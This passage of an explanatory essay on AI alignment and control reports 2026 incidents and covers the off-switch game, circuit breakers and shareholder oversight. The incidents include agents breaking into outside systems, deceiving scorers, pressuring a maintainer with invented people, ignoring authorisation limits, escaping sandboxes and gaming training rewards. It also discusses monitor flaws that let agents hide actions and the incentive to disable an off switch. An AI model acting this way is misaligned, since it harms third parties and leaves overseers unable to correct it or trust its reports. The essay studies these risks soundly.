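|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
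| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nothing in the list resembles the drive LeCun describes. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and that was enough to lead hundreds of them to break into another company's computers. The 66 agents interested in equipment and credentials are an example of gathering resources as a means to other aims. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

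The evidence for self-preservation is much weaker. Some agents gave up their own chance of success, and a few wrecked their own runs, to get information that could only help others. This would be unexpected if every agent protected itself, but it makes sense if the agents had come to share an aim.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, though one agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered the plan manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. They also found only rare and weak signs that agents meant to deceive people, although many tried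 to deceive the automatic scorer.

An agent's written reasoning has the same weakness as a chatbot's "thinking" display. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on finding the others. Hinton told the Guardian, as reported by the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, that agents don't really mean such words and only imitate what people say. The same caution applies when an agent calls its own behaviour altruistic, and how it used its time and computing budget is better evidence.

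Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

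### Mythos 5 and a volunteer who said no

A second case involved different models and a different tester, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

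Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 instances of misbehaviour, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, but had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). The name fits because the genie in a story grants the wish as worded and ignores any limits the wisher forgot to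 state.

Clearer instructions help only if an AI system follows them. AISI later ran simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, again without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested fewer times. Astra sometimes completed an attack after being told that anything not listed was off limits. It may have recognised that the targets were simulated, which would make the attacks less alarming, but it would still have ignored its instructions.

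### Persistence and permission

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after its own tests. The model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting truthfully what it had done. However, it was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

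How training works may explain the trade-off. An agent that carries on without asking for permission may finish the task and earn a reward it might have missed by stopping to ask. Unless the scorer also penalises overstepping, training for persistence will tend to strengthen both good and bad ways of persisting. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it shelved the model, so this is only a plausible explanation.

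The episode shows that a newer model can be less aligned than an older one even when its developer is trying to improve it. It also shows that OpenAI could measure the decline and was willing to give up a launch because of it. A fault that appears in tests is much less dangerous than one that appears only after thousands of firms depend on the model.

### Evidence that alignment can improve

Training has already made AI systems far more obedient than they would otherwise be. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on people's examples and ratings. People preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, even though the original had more than 100 times as many parameters. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Today's assistants usually answer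 the question because they have been trained to.

Developers have also reduced deception directly. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two models to recall and apply written rules against hiding or misreporting their actions, then tested them in situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising more often that they were being tested, and some serious failures remained. Still, a roughly thirtyfold reduction is good evidence that training can affect such behaviour.

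MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise reduced its other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although it still cheated. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. The method worked without a perfect scorer, which suggests that understanding why a model misbehaves can sometimes lead to a simple fix.

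Even the reports of misbehaviour contain reassuring evidence. In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action of this kind, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems, although agents often explore their surroundings. AISI had also chosen conditions to bring out the models' most dangerous abilities. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and reward the correct behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. But OpenAI said publicly that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

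The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. If an agent does something seriously unauthorised in one task out of 10,000, a million tasks a day produce 100 such actions. If the rate falls to one in 100,000 while the number of tasks rises to 100 million, there will be 1,000 a day. Alignment has to improve faster than use grows for the total to fall. The measured rates also mostly cover behaviour that people can judge at the time.

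### Mothers and infants

Hinton doubts that humans can keep much more intelligent systems submissive, and proposes making the systems care about them instead. "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies," he told a Toronto conference, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He considers a mother and her baby the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. BetaKit quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that no one has shown how to build such a system.

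A baby has less control than Hinton's comparison implies. Its crying directs its mother in a weak sense, because she wants to fix what is wrong. But she decides what the crying means, and if the baby screams at a vaccination, she holds it still. It cannot correct her if she feeds it the wrong thing, and it cannot dismiss her. The baby is treated well because of what its mother wants, so the comparison describes people being treated well after they have lost control. A baby also grows out of its dependence, which people might never do with AI systems.

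Maternal care is also less reliable than the comparison suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented that mothers in many societies abandoned newborns when food or help was scarce. Even after millions of years of evolution, this care depends on a mother's circumstances.

Hinton expects AI systems that care about people to keep caring even if they can change their own programming, because a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. The reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to any other aim. If developers got the caring slightly wrong and built, for example, a system that keeps people safe by never letting them take risks, that system would have the same reason to resist correction. The proposal therefore depends on people getting the aim right while they can still change it.

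LeCun responded in 2025 that he had been proposing something similar for years: systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include submission to humans and empathy. He and Hinton agree that AI systems should have built-in concern for people, but they differ over obedience. A system built both to obey people and to care about them would sometimes have to choose between the two, as when someone orders it to help her do something that will ruin her.

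Others hope that AI systems will come to care about humans without anyone building that in. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a forum essay, suggests that a sufficiently capable and knowledgeable system would identify with humans as its precursors and want to preserve them. When a commenter objected that chimpanzees have few rights, the essay's author cited Jane Goodall, who defended them for decades. But Goodall was unusual, as another commenter replied, and not because she was more intelligent. Most people who wish chimpanzees well still put other things first. The author answers that a superintelligence would have enough attention to care about much more, but attention is not the only limit. Turning a forest into a plantation destroys the chimpanzees' home even if the planter has attention to spare for them.

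Carlsmith's essay on gentleness is partly about how people should treat AI systems. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent many summers among them in Alaska, until one killed him and his companion in 2003. Treadwell's gentleness did not ensure that the bears would be gentle in return. Carlsmith still thinks people should approach AI systems with some gentleness as well as caution, because it may be possible to wrong them. If it is, making them serve people unconditionally could itself be a wrong. Hinton's proposal that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves raises the same difficulty.

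### Whose instructions an aligned system follows

Even if alignment works perfectly and every AI system does what people intend, it still matters whose intentions each system follows. At a furniture maker that uses an AI purchasing system, the manager wants reliable suppliers, the owner wants low costs, and the company that developed the system forbids certain deals. Meanwhile, the timber merchant's system, which is just as well aligned, negotiates for a higher price.

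Developers settle such conflicts with a ranking that ordinary users can't change. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the person using it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a similar order of trust. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

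Agents may also follow instructions from sources that nobody intended them to obey. At Hugging Face, 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Another agent, under pressure to sacrifice its own run, reasoned, "We should obey collective." A researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, and that the agents may have taken each other's requests as orders. If so, at least part of the trouble came from agents obeying the wrong party.

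Ranking people does not help when several have an equal say and disagree. Imagine that three equal owners of the firm must choose between cheap, local and certified timber:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheap | Local | Certified |
| Ben | Local | Certified | Cheap |
| Cora | Certified | Cheap | Local |

Two of the three owners prefer cheap to local, two prefer local to certified, and two prefer certified to cheap, so each option loses to another by majority vote. If the system first asks the owners to choose between cheap and local, and then puts the winner against certified, certified wins. If it starts with local and certified, cheap wins. The system can obey every vote and still determine the result by choosing the order. It can do this without any hidden aim, because somebody has to choose an order and the owners may have left that to the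 system as a routine task.

An AI system that obeys one person perfectly is also a problem, because it would never refuse her orders, whereas police officers and soldiers sometimes do. Developers may therefore want AI systems to refuse some orders on principle. But a system that can refuse orders might refuse the wrong ones, including those from people who need to correct it. Anthropic's constitution is meant to limit this danger by letting Claude decline to take part in something while forbidding it to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or stop Claude. This protects people's control only to the extent that training has made Claude follow the document, and only if somebody can tell when it hasn't.

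## Stopping, limiting and checking AI systems

Even if an AI system never resisted shutdown, somebody would still have to shut it down. An off switch gives that person a way to stop the system, but they also need to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do while there is still time, and be able to cope without the system.

Employees of the American trading firm Knight Capital lacked most of this on 1 August 2012, according to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued the following year. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers for routing orders. On the eighth, incoming orders now set off an old program that Knight had long stopped using. Before the market opened, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, the old program sent out millions of orders.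 Employees could see that something was badly wrong, but the firm had no written procedure for such an emergency. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old program started up there too. They took about 45 minutes to stop it, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's engineers tried to correct the system before they stopped it, and they guessed wrong about the cause. They could have disconnected the firm from the market without knowing the cause, and the firm would have lost part of a day's business. Its customers could have sent orders to another broker in the meantime, but stopping a system is much harder when its customers have no alternative.

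### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

People usually have to decide whether to stop a system before they know that it is faulty. Stopping it is worthwhile if

probability that the warning is right × harm that stopping would prevent > cost of stopping

Suppose a faulty system would do 100 units of harm. If stopping it would do 1 unit of harm, people should stop it even if they think there is only a 2% chance that it is faulty. If stopping it would do 40 units, they should wait until they are more than 40% sure, and by then the system may already have done some of its harm. If stopping it would do more than 100 units, they should leave it running even when they are certain that it is faulty.

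A hospital that fills 3,000 prescriptions a day might hand the checking of them to an AI system. In the first year it still employs its 50 pharmacists, who can each check 60 prescriptions a day, so they can do all the work if somebody switches the system off. A few years later only ten pharmacists remain. They can check 600 prescriptions a day, so a three-day shutdown leaves 7,200 waiting. The system may be no more capable than it was in the first year. Stopping it is more disruptive only because the hospital cut pharmacists to save on salaries, and the hospital can't quickly replace them, since pharmacists take years to train.

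Switching off the hospital's AI system does even more harm when the organisations around the hospital depend on AI systems too. Its ten pharmacists can't dispense a drug that the wholesaler's system hasn't shipped, and the wholesaler may ship nothing until a payment system confirms that the hospital can pay. People who switched off all three systems would also have to work out what order to restart them in.

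American hospitals had a similar experience in February 2024, without AI. Change Healthcare, which processes claims and payments for much of the country's health system, found criminals in its network and disconnected its own systems to contain the attack. Many pharmacies could no longer check patients' insurance, and many hospitals went unpaid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care and 94% reported financial damage. The criminals caused part of this harm by encrypting data, but disconnecting the systems also hurt many organisations that had done nothing wrong, even though it was probably the right decision.

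In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define the seriousness of a loss of control partly by how hard it is to stop. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call an event that is fairly easy to contain a "deviation". A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, perhaps costly, to contain. A "strict" one is permanent and as severe as human extinction. By this measure, the same fault in an AI system could go from a deviation to a bounded loss of control simply because more hospitals had come to rely on the system.

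Because the scale combines control with harm, it has no obvious place for a world in which people live comfortably but can't stop the AI systems. Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain, but their advice still applies to it. They recommend that before deploying an AI system in critical infrastructure, people examine whether its failure would spread to other systems and prepare an emergency plan that is easy to carry out. The hospital could follow this advice by keeping more pharmacists and rehearsing a day without the system. Both cost money every year and help only when something goes wrong, so a hospital under financial pressure will be tempted to do without them.

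### The off-switch game

People would have to catch fewer problems themselves if AI systems asked before doing anything doubtful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to ask. Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, was a co-author.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that will affect a human. It can act without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

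Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

which is better than switching itself off. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops the robot when it is bad, so asking her is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. She would press it only if the action would harm her, and the robot's goal is to avoid harming her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by asking a human who always judges correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

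Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking her is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

Asking is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 4, only while her error rate e is below one third. If she errs 40% of the time, asking is worth 3.2, and the robot would serve her better by acting alone. If acting alone requires disabling the switch, the robot has a reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because a toddler can't tell good driving from bad.

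People whom AI systems outthink could end up in the toddler's position even if the systems want only what is best for them. As the systems' plans become harder to follow, people will judge more of them wrongly, so e rises. Meanwhile, a more capable system may be surer of what its actions will do, and this lowers the error rate at which asking still pays. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, then asking is better than acting alone only while

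e < 2(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking pays while people err less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent too confident in its own estimates will be hard to correct when it is wrong, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making a robot uncertain enough to accept oversight has greater drawbacks when it has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for systems meant to run a company.

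The kind of mistake people make matters too. If a person approves everything, the expected value stays at 4, the same as if the robot had acted alone. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came close to this, refusing only 13.6% of them. If people like them also wrongly stopped 3% of good actions, asking them would be worth 8 × 0.97 − 4 × 0.864, or about 4.3. The robot would gain only about 0.3 by asking, and even a short delay could outweigh that.

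This result depends on strong assumptions. The robot's only aim is the human's good, so the result doesn't apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score. There is one human, who has consistent preferences and sees what the robot proposes, whereas the three owners of the furniture maker couldn't agree on which timber to buy. The robot loses nothing by asking, and the game ends after one decision. Her answer is also the only way for the robot to learn what she wants. If it could find out in some other way, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it might disable the switch, get the information and then decide for itself. Developers also don't build today's language models to calculate expected values like this, so the game describes an incentive that a system might have, and it is unknown how strongly that incentive would affect a real system.

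Developers could instead train a system to accept correction regardless of how often people are wrong, which is roughly the aim of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the example, if people are wrong half the time, asking them is worth 2 units and acting alone is worth 4, so they lose 2 units on average by keeping the switch. They may still want to keep it, because the figure of 4 is the robot's own estimate, and if people can't judge the action, they probably can't judge the estimate either.

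### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading shows what people can do when machines act too fast for a person to approve each action. The best-documented failure is the 2010 "flash crash", which two American regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described in a joint report that September.

Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The group had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

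High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and soon began to sell them, largely to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few outside buyers had appeared. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The fund's program sold all its contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

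At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The rule applies when the next trades would push the price beyond a preset range. During the halt, the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came in. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. No official could have worked out what was happening in five seconds.

A single recovery doesn't prove that the halt worked, but the shares of individual companies provide a rough comparison. No halt applied to them on every exchange, because the market-wide halt then in force required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by only about 9%. Many of these shares kept trading at absurd prices after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and their programs made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from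 their earlier value. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Many firms' own systems had paused automatically when prices began to swing, so that staff could assess the risk. This was prudent for each firm, but stopping only some of the machines made things worse because it took buyers out of the market when sellers needed them. The exchange's halt, by contrast, applied to everyone trading the E-Mini at the same time.

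### Where limits set in advance work

American regulators and exchanges have since tightened the rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. The two 15-minute stops do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. For most of the day, shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

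The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On one of those days the index still closed 12% lower, because investors still wanted to sell after the pause. A badly chosen limit can do harm. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, the rule closed the market twice in four trading days, and the regulator dropped it.

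Markets are unusually well suited to such limits. Prices are public, so a collapse is easy to notice. Officials wrote the rule in advance, so they don't have to decide what to do during a collapse, and they can enforce the rule because orders pass through exchanges. The disruption is tolerable because most trades can wait 15 minutes. If a trade was plainly a mistake, the exchange may also cancel it.

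Hospitals and supply chains lack several of these advantages. A surgical patient can't wait while somebody investigates the scheduling system, and no single number shows that a company's purchasing has gone wrong. An AI system that can send emails and hire contractors has many ways to act, so no single exchange can block them all. Regulators also wrote the market rules after the crashes of 1987 and 2010. They could learn from those crashes because the damage was mostly reversible.

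Limits are still useful outside markets, especially where people are slow to notice faults. For a system that spends money,

largest possible loss = daily spending limit × days until somebody notices

If the furniture maker lets its purchasing system spend at most $20,000 a day, a fault can cost the firm up to $100,000 if somebody discovers it after five days, and up to $1.08 million if nobody discovers it for 54 days. The limit doesn't help with harm that isn't measured in money, since one cheap order is enough to buy illegally logged timber. If the limit instead applies to each order, the system may split a large order into several small ones.

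Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs for its task. They warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more. A limit that the user can raise with one click is therefore weaker than one that needs a second person's consent to raise, though requiring consent will delay the firm whenever a legitimate order exceeds the limit.

### The training pauses of 2026

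In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work because of how their models had behaved.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments it uses for training | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
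| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still stopped on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI's summer pauses, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The company first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. Smaller-scale training and tests continued, so Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) was right to describe a pause in "some aspects" of training. The large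 run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while the company still held back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI's September training pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company repaired these before it restarted training. It resumed on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

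Anthropic began pausing work before its models' break-ins became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them for ways to cheat. In April it froze all changes, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. In the summer it paused tests and further training after finding that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

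In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the training. Anthropic was correcting the model rather than stopping it, and this was easy because nobody outside the company was using it yet.

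In every case, the company decided what to stop and when to restart. The pauses show that AI developers can give up speed for safety, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But no hospital or payroll depends on a model still in training, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether anyone would switch off a model that millions of people rely on. A single company would also find it hard to sustain a pause while its rivals continue, and Anthropic says it would like the whole industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together.

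OpenAI also changed its rule for emergencies. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is a good default because the teams have to stop the activity if they are unsure. But OpenAI allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so the activity could continue for an hour before anyone stopped it. Knight Capital lost $460 million in less time than that. For Astra's customers, OpenAI therefore lets software stop suspicious activity automatically, and warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

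### A break-in that nobody noticed

None of these arrangements helps if nobody notices the problem. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

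OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, exactly three months after the break-in.

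The harm was small. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in at the time. Although the government's systems had refused the agent's requests, the agent found a way round them, and nobody received a useful warning. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

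American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A kill switch would have made no difference in June, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. That is a substantial running cost, which a company in a hurry could avoid by monitoring less.

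AI systems can help people check other AI systems, but this gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Anthropic reports that improving its monitoring becomes harder as models advance. People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes treated flagged training environments as false alarms, so flawed ones stayed in use longer than they should have.

Outside reviewers may find flaws that a company's own staff have missed. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Unless a law requires outside audits, OpenAI largely decides whether anyone checks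 them.

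## Control through ownership, law and politics

Shareholders routinely control people who know more than they do. A retired teacher who owns shares in a drug company couldn't run a clinical trial, but the company's managers still work partly for her benefit and may go to prison if they steal from her. Chimpanzees never had this kind of power over humans. The shareholder's position is a counterexample to the rule that people can't keep control of those who outthink them, but how far it applies to AI depends on why the arrangement works.

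### How shareholders control abler managers

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means pointed out that shares in large American companies were so widely scattered that managers largely controlled the companies. Shareholders have five main tools for keeping managers in check. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, and they rely on outside auditors to check the accounts. The board can dismiss managers, and it pays them partly in shares so that they gain when shareholders do. Shareholders or prosecutors can also take managers to court.

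Shareholders can use these tools without knowing how to run the company, because a manager has a lot to lose. Cheating doesn't pay her as long as

gain from cheating < chance that somebody catches her × what she would then lose

Suppose a supplier offers an executive a $2 million bribe, and she would lose $10 million in future pay if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is above 20%, her expected loss is larger than the bribe. The people who check on her can therefore keep her honest even if they are much less able than she is and miss most of what she does.

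These tools sometimes fail. Enron's auditors approved accounts that hid the energy company's debts, and its shares fell from about $90 in 2000 to less than $1 by the end of 2001. Its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent 12 years in prison, but that did not restore the shareholders' money.

Dismissal also depends on more than the legal right to dismiss. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning during a scandal on 12 November 2026, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. In its account, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the next few days. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but had reinstated him by 23 November, after pressure from President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November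 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board whose company depended on one AI system could be just as unable to make a dismissal last, even if nobody lobbied on the system's behalf.

### When the manager is an AI system

Several of the tools work only because managers are human.

| Tool | Its hold on a human manager | Its hold on an AI system |
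|---|---|---|
| Votes | Directors who ignore shareholders may lose their seats | Shareholders can still choose who sets the system's goals |
| Audits | She can seldom fake records without accomplices | Auditors can read complete logs, but may need AI to understand them |
| Pay | She wants the money | None |
| Dismissal | She loses income and reputation | The board can replace the system, which helps only if the new one behaves differently |
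| Courts | She fears fines and prison | None directly, but courts can punish the company or the developer |

An AI system has no salary, career or freedom to lose, so the threat of losing them, which keeps a human manager honest, doesn't apply to it. The threat of replacement might deter it if it has aims that replacement would frustrate, but would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes, as it does for people.

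Fraud in a human company usually requires accomplices, and any of them may report it. Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, warned the chairman in August 2001 that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. AI staff may be less likely to raise such concerns. Investigators found no OpenAI agent that had alerted a human to the attack on Hugging Face.

In one respect, owners would be better off with an AI manager than a human one, because they could test it more thoroughly. A board can't offer a candidate for chief executive 1,000 fake bribes before hiring her, but it can do this to an AI system. If the system refuses all of them, the board can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than three in every 1,000 offers of the same kind. This estimate applies to real bribes only if they resemble the fake ones and the system doesn't recognise the tests.

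Courts can still hold the people behind an AI system responsible for what it does. Jay Clayton heads the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is its official term for AI). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Liability gives the developer's managers a fear of loss that the system lacks, but it can prevent harm only while those managers can control the system.

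Shareholders may also hand their voting decisions over to AI systems. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using outside firms to advise it on voting its clients' shares in American companies, and turned to its own AI tool for the analysis. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, but that person can still always vote the way an AI system recommends.

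### What ownership secures

Owning a company means that courts and police will back the owner's claims against other people. Shares give the owner a vote, a claim on profits and the right to sell, but they don't make a machine obey. Musk keeps voting control of his companies so that investors who want quick profits can't interrupt projects that take many years, according to a Chinese translation of his October interview with Isaacson. Those votes give him control over people, but he told The Economist that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber quotes him telling Isaacson that not even the supposedly rich will control AI, because it will control itself.

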